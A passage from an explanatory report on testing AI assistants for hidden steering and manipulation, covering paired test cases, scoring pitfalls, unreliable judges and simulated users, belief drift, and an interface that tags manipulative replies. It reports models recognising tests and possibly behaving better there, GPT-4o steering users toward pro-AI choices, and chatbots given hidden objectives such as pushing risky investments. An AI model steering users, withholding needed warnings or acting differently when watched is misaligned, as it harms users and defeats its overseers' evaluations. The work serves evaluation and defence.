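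A fair model can also look biased by chance in a single comparison. If it mentioned each drawback half the time, independently of the others, it would show a gap of 0.6 or more in its operator's favour in about one of every 18 comparisons. Its average gap over 20 comparisons would reach 0.2 only about three times in a thousand.

Reversing the truth is harder, because a tester can't make ibuprofen safe with warfarin. But they can invent a drug and write two versions of a document about it, one reporting a dangerous interaction and the other reporting none. Suppose one assistant warns 95% of users when given the version that reports a danger and 5% when given the other, while a second assistant warns 95% and 85%. Both would score the same on a test that included only dangerous drugs, even though the second assistant's warnings hardly depend on the evidence.

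The Moon-landing case needs a different reversal, in which one user says NASA faked the landings, another says they were real, and both ask why the flag moved. The tone of the replies may differ, but the facts should be the same. For the physics student, the tester can pair the question about the two heavy balls with one about the two skydivers, where weight does make a difference.

A developer may want to combine all of this into one score. Suppose the test has 100 cases where the assistant must mention something and 900 that check for steering.

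| Assistant | Necessary facts told | Steering cases passed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 10 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 91.0% |
| Informing | 95 of 100 | 810 of 900 | 90.5% |
| Pushy | 98 of 100 | 450 of 900 | 54.8% |

The silent assistant ranks first even though it leaves 90 people in 100 without a warning they need. It also does well on the insurance question, because it names none of the drawbacks of either policy and so has a gap of zero.

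Giving both parts equal weight would fix this example, since the silent assistant would drop to 55% and the informing one would score 92.5%. But an assistant that scored 100% on steering and 60% on telling would still tie with one that scored 80% on both. Setting a minimum for each part before running the test is safer. With both minimums at 90%, only the informing assistant passes.

### How the tests can fail

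A model may behave better when it recognises a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use. Shown one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, and people would have done so about 92% of the time. A question about two insurance policies with exactly five drawbacks each looks a lot like a test, so developers should build test cases from real conversations, with the users' permission and without their personal details.

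Researchers can also vary the cues a model gets about its situation. *cui bono chatgpt 4o shows non deceptive strategic persuasion* adapted APE to put GPT-4o in AI-safety research scenarios and measure how often it steered the user towards pro-AI choices. The context suggested either a test or real deployment, and more steering in deployment would have counted as deceptive. GPT-4o did steer users, but not deceptively in this sense. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model may still treat a scenario as a test when the prompt says it is real.

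The judges can also be wrong, and a judge trained on similar data to the model may share its blind spots. If both give Birch's worst drawback little weight, the judge won't flag a response that omits it. APE's judge matched human judgments on 84% of messages when it only had to classify whether a message was an attempt to persuade. When Kowal and colleagues had it rate the strength of each attempt on a 100-point scale, it did little better than chance and gave a score of 85 suspiciously often.

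GPT-4o's attempt rate on the most extreme statements varied only a little between judges, from 56% to 65%. This shows that the judges agree, but they could all be making the same mistake. A fixed list of material points helps, because answering "Did the reply mention the excess on claims?" requires much less judgment than answering "Was the reply manipulative?" People with opposing interests should write the list together.

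Simulated users are another source of error. When Kowal and colleagues replaced the GPT-4o user with one played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o's refusals on those statements fell from 28% to 19% under the same instructions. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro used more manipulative tactics with simulated users than with real ones. Simulated users are fine for comparing two versions of an assistant, but percentages from those tests may not apply to real people.

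Nearly all of these experiments measure one conversation, so they would miss a slow drift. If an assistant moved people by 0.2 points on a 100-point scale in each conversation, and nothing moved them back, it would have moved them 20 points after 100 conversations.

In PUPPET, individual belief changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points. With that much variation, a researcher would need roughly 190,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the 0.2-point effect after one conversation. About 20 people in each group would be enough to detect the 20-point effect after 100 conversations, if beliefs varied no more over that period. Real drift is unlikely to be this steady, but researchers would still learn far more by following a few hundred volunteers for months than by running another large study of single conversations.

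### Showing users the tactics

No test will catch all steering, so researchers have also tried exposing it during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface that adds a small tag to any reply that uses emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on the reply highlights the manipulative phrase, names the tactic and describes the hidden incentive it may serve. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice also warns that the chatbot could be manipulative.

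The researchers tested the interface with 488 Americans who asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective, such as steering people towards risky investments. On a 100-point scale, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's objective without the interface and 3.3 points with it. People who saw the tags also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less, though their plans to act on its advice fell by a smaller amount. They challenged its motives in fewer than one message in twenty.

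But the tags were accurate because they came from the chatbot. The researchers had it plan each tactic before it wrote a reply, and the interface displayed the plan. A company that wanted to steer its users wouldn't supply such a plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to label replies from the text alone, two human annotators agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model agreed with them barely more often than chance.

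Everyone in the trial also talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the trial can't show how the tags would affect trust in an honest one. Suppose 1% of an assistant's replies are manipulative, and a detector catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. In 1,000 replies, it would flag 8 manipulative ones and 99 honest ones. An accurate warning that warfarin can cause serious bleeding could easily be tagged as emotional pressure, and the user might then ignore the warning.

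Until detectors improve, showing users the stake is more practical, since the operator already knows it. The shop's assistant could state that the shop sells Birch. Disclosure won't always protect people. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which some disclosures backfired, for example by making people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. The shop should therefore test the notice too, by checking whether customers who see it learn more about Birch's drawbacks.
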